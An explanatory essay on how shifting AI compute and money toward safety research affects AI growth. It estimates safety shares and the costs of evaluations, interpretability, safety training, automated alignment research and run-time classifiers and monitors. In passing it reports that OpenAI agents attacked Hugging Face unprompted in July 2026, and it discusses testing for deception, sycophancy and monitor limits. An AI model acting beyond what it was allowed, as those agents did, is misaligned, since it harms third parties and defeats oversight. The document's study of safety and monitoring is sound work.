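# Does redirecting AI compute and funding to safety research reduce total AI growth?

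## What is being moved, and what counts as AI growth?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need computing capacity, known as compute. It is measured in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or the number of arithmetic operations performed. Compute is expensive and often scarce, so companies have to decide what to use it for. During 2026 a growing number of researchers, executives and policy groups argued that companies should spend less of it on making models stronger and more on making them safe. Some people object that AI would then grow more slowly, while others favour the idea for that reason. Whether growth would slow depends a good deal on which kind of growth they mean and on who gives up the compute.

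### The three uses of compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) sorts a company's compute into three uses. Capability research is training stronger models and running the experiments that improve them. Safety research is work to make models less likely to cause harm, including alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and evaluation (testing what it can and will do). The third use is customer inference. Inference means running a finished model, here to answer questions, write code or do other paid work.

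Real accounts are messier than this. Run-time safeguards, the classifiers and monitors that check a model while people use it, exist for safety but run alongside customer inference and grow with it. Some chips sit idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists safeguards and idle chips separately in a made-up example of a company's accounts, with 64 percent of compute in capability research, 19 percent serving customers, 4 percent in safeguards and 7 percent idle. Much research also belongs under two headings. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities", and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart.

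Still, the simple version is enough to show the main constraint. Write *x* for the share of compute in capability research, *s* for the share in safety research and *i* for the share in customer inference. If no chip is idle, then

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

For the reference case, Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. An extra percentage point for safety has to come from one of the other two. In Gan's model, taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities, while taking it from capability research does delay them. The AI Futures Project suggests legal minimums of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

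A company can partly avoid taking compute from other uses by buying more chips for safety research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, split as in Gan's reference case, and buys another 100, all for safety. Capability research keeps its 50 units and customers keep their 45, but their shares of the total halve. Both amounts would have doubled if the company had split the new chips the same way as the old ones.

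The equation also treats all chips as interchangeable. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But in the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them. For example, a data centre built for training might not work well for serving customers.

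### Four measures of growth

"AI growth" can refer to at least four quantities. Two are inputs, namely installed compute, which is the stock of AI chips in operation whoever uses them, and the money that companies spend on chips, electricity, buildings and staff. The other two are closer to results. Services delivered are what users get out of AI, which in Gan's account depends on both how much inference capacity serves them and how good the models are. The pace of capability gains is how fast the best models improve. Researchers track it with composite test scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or by the date a model first reaches some milestone.

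These can diverge. For example, the company with 100 units might double its compute in six months, the rate Gan assumes, while moving ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety.

| | At the start | Six months later, no shift | Six months later, with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Capability research | 50 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
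| Safety research | 5 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Customer inference | 45 (45%) | 90 (45%) | 90 (45%) |

Installed compute doubles with or without the shift, and spending on chips roughly doubles too. Customers have 90 units in both cases, though the models they use may be somewhat weaker. The loss falls on capability research, which has 80 units. That is 60 percent more than it had six months earlier, but 20 percent less than it would have had without the shift. Progress may not fall by the same 20 percent, since in Gan's model the pace falls by less than the compute does. If customers had given up the ten points instead, they would have 70 units rather than 90, and capability research would have its full 100.

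The table is based on the assumption that the company buys the same number of chips in either case. But a company with weaker models or less capacity to sell may earn less and buy fewer chips the following year. Its installed compute would then also fall behind, though later.

### Compute, money and people

Some proposals and pledges would move compute, and others would move money. According to Gan, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give safety work 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. Because that amount is fixed, it falls to 10 percent of the company's compute once the total doubles, and to 5 percent after another doubling. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Money can also pay salaries or fund outside groups, so it is hard to tell from a budget share how much compute would move.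 Even money meant for compute does not buy it immediately, because demand has historically exceeded the available capacity, according to Anthropic.

A company can also move people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was transferring a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Such a transfer leaves installed compute unchanged, but it may still slow capability gains if capability work is short of skilled researchers. It may also do little for safety if the researchers lack chips for their experiments. Staff and compute are becoming harder to separate. The AI Futures Project counts running AI systems as part of capability research, alongside training and experiments, because models now do some of the work that employees used to do.

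### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier is the most capable models at a given time). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by August. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace deliberately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprinted the full text and reported that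 OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. thezvi stressed that the signers were asking for tools to use later, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

The signers also said that companies had not already slowed down because each is under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the standard comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, thinks the comparison may be too pessimistic. He argues that if the danger is great enough, a company or country that expects its rival to hold back has good reason to hold back as well, and the difficulty is getting both to expect it. He concedes that this fails if one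 side does not believe in the danger.

In September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he argued, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He did not propose a halt, but he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he expects a slower pace to let companies put more resources into alignment, interpretability and testing.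 Larsen and Dean instead treat the transfer of compute to safety work as the means of slowing down.

The evidence for Amodei's first reason is mixed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. Both findings could be right, since they were made some months apart and the first covers a single company while the second covers the industry.

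By the end of November, the debate had turned to specific rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime.

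### Slower growth, or growth of another kind?

Some writers propose shifting compute in order to slow AI growth. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines this kind of "pacing" as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. Larsen and Dean would cap capability research at 15 percent of compute and leave the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the period of very fast progress they expect once AI does the research itself.

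IFP makes the best case for the rival answer, that only the pattern of growth changes. It proposes that policymakers identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work into safety research, serving users or building new applications. IFP argues that this pacing "need not entail slowing innovation overall", because more people would benefit from existing models and progress that nobody has made safe may not last anyway. It also worries that if the risks materialise with no plan in place, a frightened public may demand a much blunter response, such as a ban on new data centres, which would hold back every kind of AI growth.

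The two positions are closer than they sound. Larsen and Dean measure capability against the path it would otherwise have taken. IFP uses a broad sense of innovation that includes services, and when it discusses capability, it compares it with the present, saying that paced research might still improve models much faster than today. Progress can arrive a year later than it otherwise would and still be faster than it was in 2026. However, IFP does not estimate how much innovation the redirected compute would produce, so its claim that the total need not fall is only about what is possible. Larsen and Dean do give a number, but it comes from a model of a kind of progress that has not yet happened.

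The table above leaves out four effects that both sides have to account for. Capability spillover is the part of safety research that also makes models more capable, which makes up for some of the capability research given up. A rebound effect occurs when saving a resource leads people to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Leakage is activity that one company or country gives up and another takes over. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the case that worries American policymakers most and concludes that Chinese developers would gain less ground than many people assume, partly because they learn so much from American models. An overhang is unused room for rapid progress that builds up while capability work is held back, as it would if companies spent a pause generating training data to use once it ended.

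## What share of compute and money goes to safety work now?

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The company published this estimate, the closest thing to a measured answer, on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes chips that were serving customers that week. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). When a project advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The estimate therefore understates safety work's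 share. Splitting the compute for these projects evenly would raise it by an amount that depends on how many there were.

Anthropic also reported that safety work received 12 percent of the compute that went to research done by AI agents. This is not in addition to the 6 percent, and it doesn't mean that the safety share doubled over time. If the agents' compute is part of the research total, the safety share of the remaining research compute must have been below 6 percent. For example, if agents accounted for a quarter of research compute, the safety share of the other three quarters would be 4 percent.

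One reason the share is so small is that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, as Infobae notes, but this probably explains only part of it. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other companies show a similar pattern. If final runs also took less than half of Anthropic's research compute, excluding them would raise the safety share from 6 percent to at most 12 percent. Another reason, which Anthropic gives as a caveat in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, is that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Safety could therefore have a larger share of the company's researchers than of its compute.

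One week is also a small sample, because the safety share changes when large training runs start or stop. If a company paused a run that was using a fifth of its research compute and left those chips idle, safety work would rise from 6 percent to 7.5 percent of the research compute in use without gaining any chips. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. The week it measured was in July. In November, the company postponed its next training run and was moving researchers into safety work, so the share may well be higher now.

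### From research compute to all compute

The share of all compute that 6 percent of research compute represents depends on how much of a company's compute goes to research. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI, which split its compute roughly evenly between research (including training) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research received a larger share in 2024.

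If a company with 1,000 units of compute used the same even split, it would have 500 units for research. If 6 percent of those went to safety research, it would get 30 units, or 3 percent of the company's total compute. This example combines Anthropic's safety share with OpenAI's split, so it describes neither company exactly.

Gan collects other estimates of the research share, mostly based on spending. The estimated share is about three quarters for OpenAI in 2024 and about 60 percent for Anthropic in 2025. The only figure for 2026 is a bound from Anthropic's financial statements. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year, which leaves at least 73 percent for research, internal use and free users.

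| Company and period | Share of compute taken as research | Safety share of all compute, at 6% of research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 73% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 75% | 4.5% |

The 73 percent could be too high or too low. It is a minimum for everything outside paying customers, but free users and internal use take an unknown part of it. If 6 percent was typical, any plausible research share still puts safety research between 3 and 4.5 percent of total compute, slightly below the 5 percent in Gan's reference case.

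Safety research uses an even smaller share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If each of the five gave 3 percent of its compute to safety research, the total would be under 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute. In principle, chips for more safety research could therefore come from outside these companies. But the companies' share of the world's chips is rising, and Epoch AI thinks it may become much larger within a few years.

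### OpenAI's pledge and the call for a third

Both well-known targets for safety are far above 6 percent, though they are percentages of different totals. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge in 2023 was for "superintelligence alignment", which means aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then, and its total has grown fast since. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge meant reserving a fifth of the 2023 total, or the equivalent of about 20,600 H100s, that amount would have been about 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and a little over 1 percent at the end of 2025.

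The calculation is rough. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. The pledge could also mean a total number of chip-hours to be used over four years, which would make the yearly amount smaller. To check whether OpenAI kept its promise, an outsider would need to know what the pledge meant and how much compute its alignment researchers used each year, and estimates of OpenAI's total compute don't show either.

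A small share of a big company's compute can also be more than a large share of a small company's. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Three percent of that is roughly 36,000, well above the 20,600 that OpenAI would have set aside under the simple reading of its pledge. The amount matters more for how many safety experiments researchers can run, while the share matters more for whether safety work is keeping up with capability work, since both draw on the same growing stock of compute.

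The other target, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is for a third of AI research spending to go to safety research and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of compute, so it isn't directly comparable, but reaching a third would be hard without moving compute. If a company spent 80 percent of its research budget on compute and 20 percent on staff, and gave safety 6 percent of the compute, safety would receive only about 25 percent of the budget even if every researcher worked on it.

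At a company like Anthropic in July, 94 percent of research compute goes to capability work, including mixed projects, and 6 percent goes to safety. If the extra safety compute came entirely from capability work, doubling the safety share to 12 percent would cut capability compute by about 6 percent, leaving it with 88 percent of research compute. Raising the safety share to a third would cut capability compute by 29 percent, leaving it with about 67 percent of research compute.

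If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, capability research would regain its earlier amount of compute about two and a half weeks after the smaller cut and three months after the larger one. Safety research now gets so little compute that doubling it would take little from capability research, but meeting the target of a third would take a sizeable amount.

### The same shares in dollars

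Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company filing that Gan cites. If safety research took between 3 and 4.4 percent of the 2026 figure, it cost roughly $170 million to $240 million that quarter, excluding salaries. This estimate assumes that safety researchers used chips of average price and that the July week was typical of the months before it.

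The growth in spending matters as much as the level. If Anthropic had kept the safety share at 3 percent, its quarterly spending on safety compute would have risen from about $42 million to about $167 million in a year. Spending on safety and on everything else would have roughly quadrupled with no shift in priorities.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A 3 percent share would be $1.5 billion, and each additional percentage point would add $500 million. If a foundation or government gave outside safety researchers $100 million a year, that would equal 0.2 percent of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget. Such funding would pay for only a small fraction of the compute that AI companies have, but it can still do a lot where salaries are the main cost or the work needs to be independent of those companies.

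### Counting publications

Outsiders can see research output more easily than compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog analysis from January 2026, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Its author gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then sorted the publications into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve for each company to track the mix over time.

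The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because, as the author concedes, Anthropic may have kept the same share of safety research while its product teams began to publish more. The numbers are also small, with OpenAI's 59 posts averaging about six a year. The analysis gives every item the same weight, whether it reports months of experiments or a minor update.

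A more basic problem is that companies choose what to publish. They have a commercial reason to keep their best capability methods secret, and less reason to hide safety results that might help everyone and improve their reputation. If a company produces 90 capability results and 10 safety results in a year, and publishes 20 of the capability results and all of the safety results, safety makes up a third of its publications but only a tenth of its results. The bias can also run the other way. Safety researchers at DeepMind whom the author knows report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, so the count may understate how much safety work happens there.

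Publication counts can't be used to estimate the share of compute that goes to safety work. They are better evidence of what a company wants to talk about. Estimating even research effort from them would require weighting each result by the staff and chips behind it, and companies rarely release that information.

### What outsiders cannot check

Epoch AI estimates companies' total compute from what they disclose about their power capacity, along with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Its 90 percent interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents. That interval is nearly 18 times as wide as the roughly 52,000 H100 equivalents that a 3 percent safety share would represent.

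Knowing the total also doesn't reveal what the chips are used for. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and these providers can tell whether a job is training or inference, according to research that Gan cites. Safety experiments are much harder to distinguish from capability experiments, since both may involve training a model and then testing it.

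More detailed figures have to come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". The 6 percent estimate came from such a release. Even Anthropic had to guess to some extent, because it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing that Gan quotes. Gan adds that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for the one week. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls and outside auditors but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

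Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor figures such as this one. They could check whether individual projects are labelled sensibly. Larsen and Dean propose a more systematic method, in which each company would log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job, then publish totals by type of use. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to game it. They think further measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent. That might be accurate enough to show whether capability research had fallen from two thirds of compute to a fifth, as in their example. But if the error is a fraction of all compute, it would be less useful for confirming a safety share of 3 or 4 percent.

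Comparing companies would also require common definitions, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists, according to Business Today. For example, if run-time safeguards took 4 percent of compute, as in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical accounts, a company that used another 3 percent for safety research could truthfully report either 3 percent or 7 percent for safety, depending on whether it counted the safeguards.

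## How much compute does safety work need?

Some safety work uses compute once per project or model, and some uses it every time a customer sends a request. Testing a model before release takes the same amount of compute whether a thousand or a hundred million people later use it, while a classifier that checks every answer needs more as use grows. The AI Futures Project makes the same distinction when it writes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, either ahead of time to do the science or at run time, for example to improve monitoring. As the stock of chips grows, one-off work takes up a smaller share of it unless the projects get bigger.

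### Evaluations

To evaluate a model, researchers have to run it. A short question and answer takes very little compute. An agent evaluation takes more, because the model gets tools and a task, such as fixing a bug in real software, and may work through dozens of steps.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, at about $46,000, or about $190 for each run of one agent through one benchmark. Running the strongest models on longer tasks costs more. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites measured costs of several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on SWE-bench Multimodal. These benchmarks measure capability, but safety tests of agents use compute in the same way. Developers also repeat these tests as a model changes,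 and thirty passes at $2,200 each would cost $66,000.

*EarlyEval* cuts the cost of testing agents by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, then stopping the run. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced the number of steps and kept the agents' scores and rankings close to those from full runs. The method may work less well for safety tests, since an agent that misbehaves late in a task would look fine in its first steps.

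Testing for rare misbehaviour takes a lot of compute because the model has to be run many times. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs, testers therefore need about 3,000 runs without any misbehaviour.

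3,000 runs cost little if each takes a minute. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that harder failures may only appear when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Their agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees. At that rate, 3,000 runs of 48 hours would cost $576,000. Testing four versions of a model for ten kinds of misbehaviour, with a separate set of runs for each combination, would cost about $23 million. Most outside testers could not afford this. A company that spends $170 million or more a quarter on compute for safety research could, but it would take up a noticeable part of the budget.

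### Interpretability

Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of *n* numbers, called activations. The autoencoder turns this list, **x**, into a much longer list of *M* features, **f**(**x**), most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from them. Training minimises

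‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**(**x**)‖₀,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt list, ‖**f**(**x**)‖₀ is the number of features in use and λ sets how strongly training penalises using many of them.

One autoencoder takes little compute to train, but it covers only one location in one layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) set out to cover two of Google's open models completely. They trained autoencoders of two sizes at three locations in every layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which has 42 layers, and a smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 26. Each of the 408 autoencoders learned from at least 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers covered only three layers.

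The project used more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, so a fifth is about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. An H100 chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need a little over 40,000 hours to do that many. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because keeping them on disk for up to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the models again.

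The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and training more than a trillion parameters.

Most interpretability papers need far less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are similar tools that imitate part of a layer's computation. Training one transcoder on a single layer took about three hours on an H200, a chip with about the same arithmetic speed as an H100. The training runs and trials of different settings on one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 300 hours in total. The compute that the paper lists for all training and evaluation adds up to roughly 900 to 1,000 H200-hours, plus at least 50,000 calls to Claude to judge the results.

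At the end of 2025, 3 percent of Anthropic's compute was equivalent to about 36,000 H100s. Those chips could supply 1,000 H100-hours in under two minutes, and the compute for the original Gemma Scope in a little over an hour. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the high cost of a full set of autoencoders limits what researchers outside industry can study.

Frontier models are probably much larger than 27 billion parameters, and the compute needed rises with model size. Doubling both the number of layers and the width *n* makes a model roughly eight times as large. Training a full set of autoencoders with the same number of features would then take about four times as much compute, because there are twice as many layers and each list of activations is twice as long. If larger models also contain twice as many concepts to find, *M* has to double too, and the training compute rises eightfold.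 Running the model to collect the activations also takes about eight times as much compute per token.

### Safety training

Safety training changes a model's behaviour after its main training, for example by showing it better answers or rewarding the answers that people prefer. The compute it takes is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens in the training examples.

Published recipes use many examples. Chen and colleagues cite roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for the open model Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, also an open model. In their own experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed safety training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of ten alignment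 failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

The comparison understates how much compute safety training needs. The early version had already had some training on alignment-related data, the audit covered only those ten failures, and the larger datasets also teach general helpfulness. Still, the final training run must have been tiny. If each example contained 2,000 tokens, the whole set would contain about 5 million, whereas large models learn from trillions of tokens in their main training. The search probably used most of the compute, since Sonnet 5 had to train and audit a large model dozens of times to find a solution that worked. Safety training on agent tasks that last for hours would also take much more compute per example.

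### Automated alignment researchers

If AI agents can do safety research, compute can replace some human research time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and a properly supervised strong model. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in compute and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

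Chen and colleagues gave the same kind of agent ten alignment failures to fix in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200. The 1,601 methods therefore took about 800 H200-hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the comparison earned $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the cost of the training chips, so the drop from the earlier $22 doesn't show that automated research became cheaper.

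The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can try many reasonable methods with few resources than that they are better researchers.

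Automated research could use a lot of compute. At $22 an hour, one agent running all year costs about $193,000, and a thousand cost $193 million. At the mid-2026 rate, 3 percent of Anthropic's compute spending would be about $670 million a year. If Anthropic gave that much to safety research and all of it went to agents, it would pay for about 3,500 of them.

The agents' experiments were small, though. Wen and colleagues' strong model had 4 billion parameters. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was within random noise, but they suspect they applied the method poorly. If agents have to experiment on larger models to find methods that work on them, each hour of their research could cost far more than $22.

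### Run-time safeguards

Run-time safeguards use compute on every request they check, but the amount varies. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, increased compute use by 23.7 percent, while a later version adds about 1 percent when it protects Claude Opus 4.0.

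*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the 23.7 percent partly from prices, multiplying the number of tokens each classifier would process by what Anthropic charges for a model of that size. If Anthropic's profit margin differs between large and small models, the share of chip time would differ somewhat from that figure.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report how the cost changed from one design to the next:

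| Design | How it works | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | One classifier reads the prompt and a smaller one reads the answer | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 |
| Production version | A probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% to a classifier | 3.5 |

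The exchange classifier was more reliable but used 50% more compute. The cascade saved compute because most traffic never reached the large classifier. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the small one uses a third of a unit, running the small one on every conversation and the large one on a tenth of them uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per conversation. Newer models and better engineering provided the rest of the saving.

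By then, the small classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the classifiers' compute. The production version replaces it with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model has already computed. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. The probe builds on interpretability research, so research done once reduced the compute that Anthropic uses on every request.

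The percentage also depends on how expensive the protected model is to run. A classifier that adds 1 percent to the cost of running a large model would add about 5 percent for a model that costs a fifth as much to run.

Gan's reference case, in which customer inference takes 45 percent of a company's compute, makes it possible to convert these figures into shares of the total. Monitoring that adds 5 percent to customer inference takes

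0.05 × 45% = 2.25%

of the company's compute. That is between half and three quarters of what safety research probably gets, which is 3 to 4.5 percent. The 2025 classifiers would have taken 10.7 percent if they had checked all customer traffic, more than twice the likely research share, while an overhead of 1 percent takes only 0.45 percent. If the company doesn't buy more chips and pays for the 5 percent monitoring out of the customers' 45 percent, customers keep about 42.9 percent and the monitor gets about 2.1.

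After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was putting "significantly more compute resources" into chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system reads the reasoning an agent writes down as it works. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI made this monitoring one of the main parts of its plan to improve oversight. Its monitor for internal coding agents already covered 99.9 percent of traffic, according to IT Brief UK. That monitor reads the whole history of a task, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and the output of any tools.

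If such monitoring covers every workload in which a model uses tools, including training and testing, the compute it needs depends on internal use as well as customer traffic. Suppose research takes 50 percent of a company's compute and a quarter of that runs AI agents. Monitoring that adds 5 percent to the agents' compute would take another 0.6 percent of the company's total compute. A monitor that reasons at length could add much more than 5 percent.

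### What makes the costs grow

Costs rise for different reasons in each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Larger models | More customer use | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Each run costs more | Little effect | Each run costs more, and repeats multiply the increase |
| Interpretability | More layers and longer activation lists to cover | Little effect | Little effect, unless researchers study whole tasks |
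| Safety training | Each example costs more | Little effect | Examples get longer |
| Automated researchers | Experiments cost more | Little effect | Experiments take longer |
| Run-time safeguards | Costs more if the monitor has to grow too | Cost rises in proportion | Cost rises at least in proportion |

If a company's customer inference compute quadruples in a year and monitoring stays at 5 percent of it, monitoring compute also quadruples. Evaluation compute stays roughly the same if the company runs the same tests on the same number of models.

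Task length can matter even more, depending on how the monitor works. A monitor that reads a task once, after it ends, reads ten times as much when the task has ten times as many steps. A monitor that rereads the task from the beginning after every step reads 1 + 2 + … + *n* steps, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is 55 for a 10-step task and 5,050 for a 100-step task, about 92 times as much. Engineers can avoid most of the repetition by storing the results of earlier reading, which is how the exchange classifier can follow an answer as the model writes it. Probes also avoid it, because they use computations the protected model has already done.

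The effect of model size is harder to predict. The monitor can be much smaller than the model it watches, so monitoring a larger model may add a smaller percentage to the compute used. But if a small monitor can no longer follow what a stronger agent is doing, the company will need a larger one.

### Chips, people and ideas

In autumn 2026, calls to slow AI development briefly pushed down shares tied to the AI build-out, according to Marketplace. Jordan Nanos, of the chip research and consulting firm SemiAnalysis, argued that investors might be wrong, because greater investment in AI security could increase demand for computing power. His claim is about growth in demand for compute, and so potentially in installed compute, not about the pace of capability gains.

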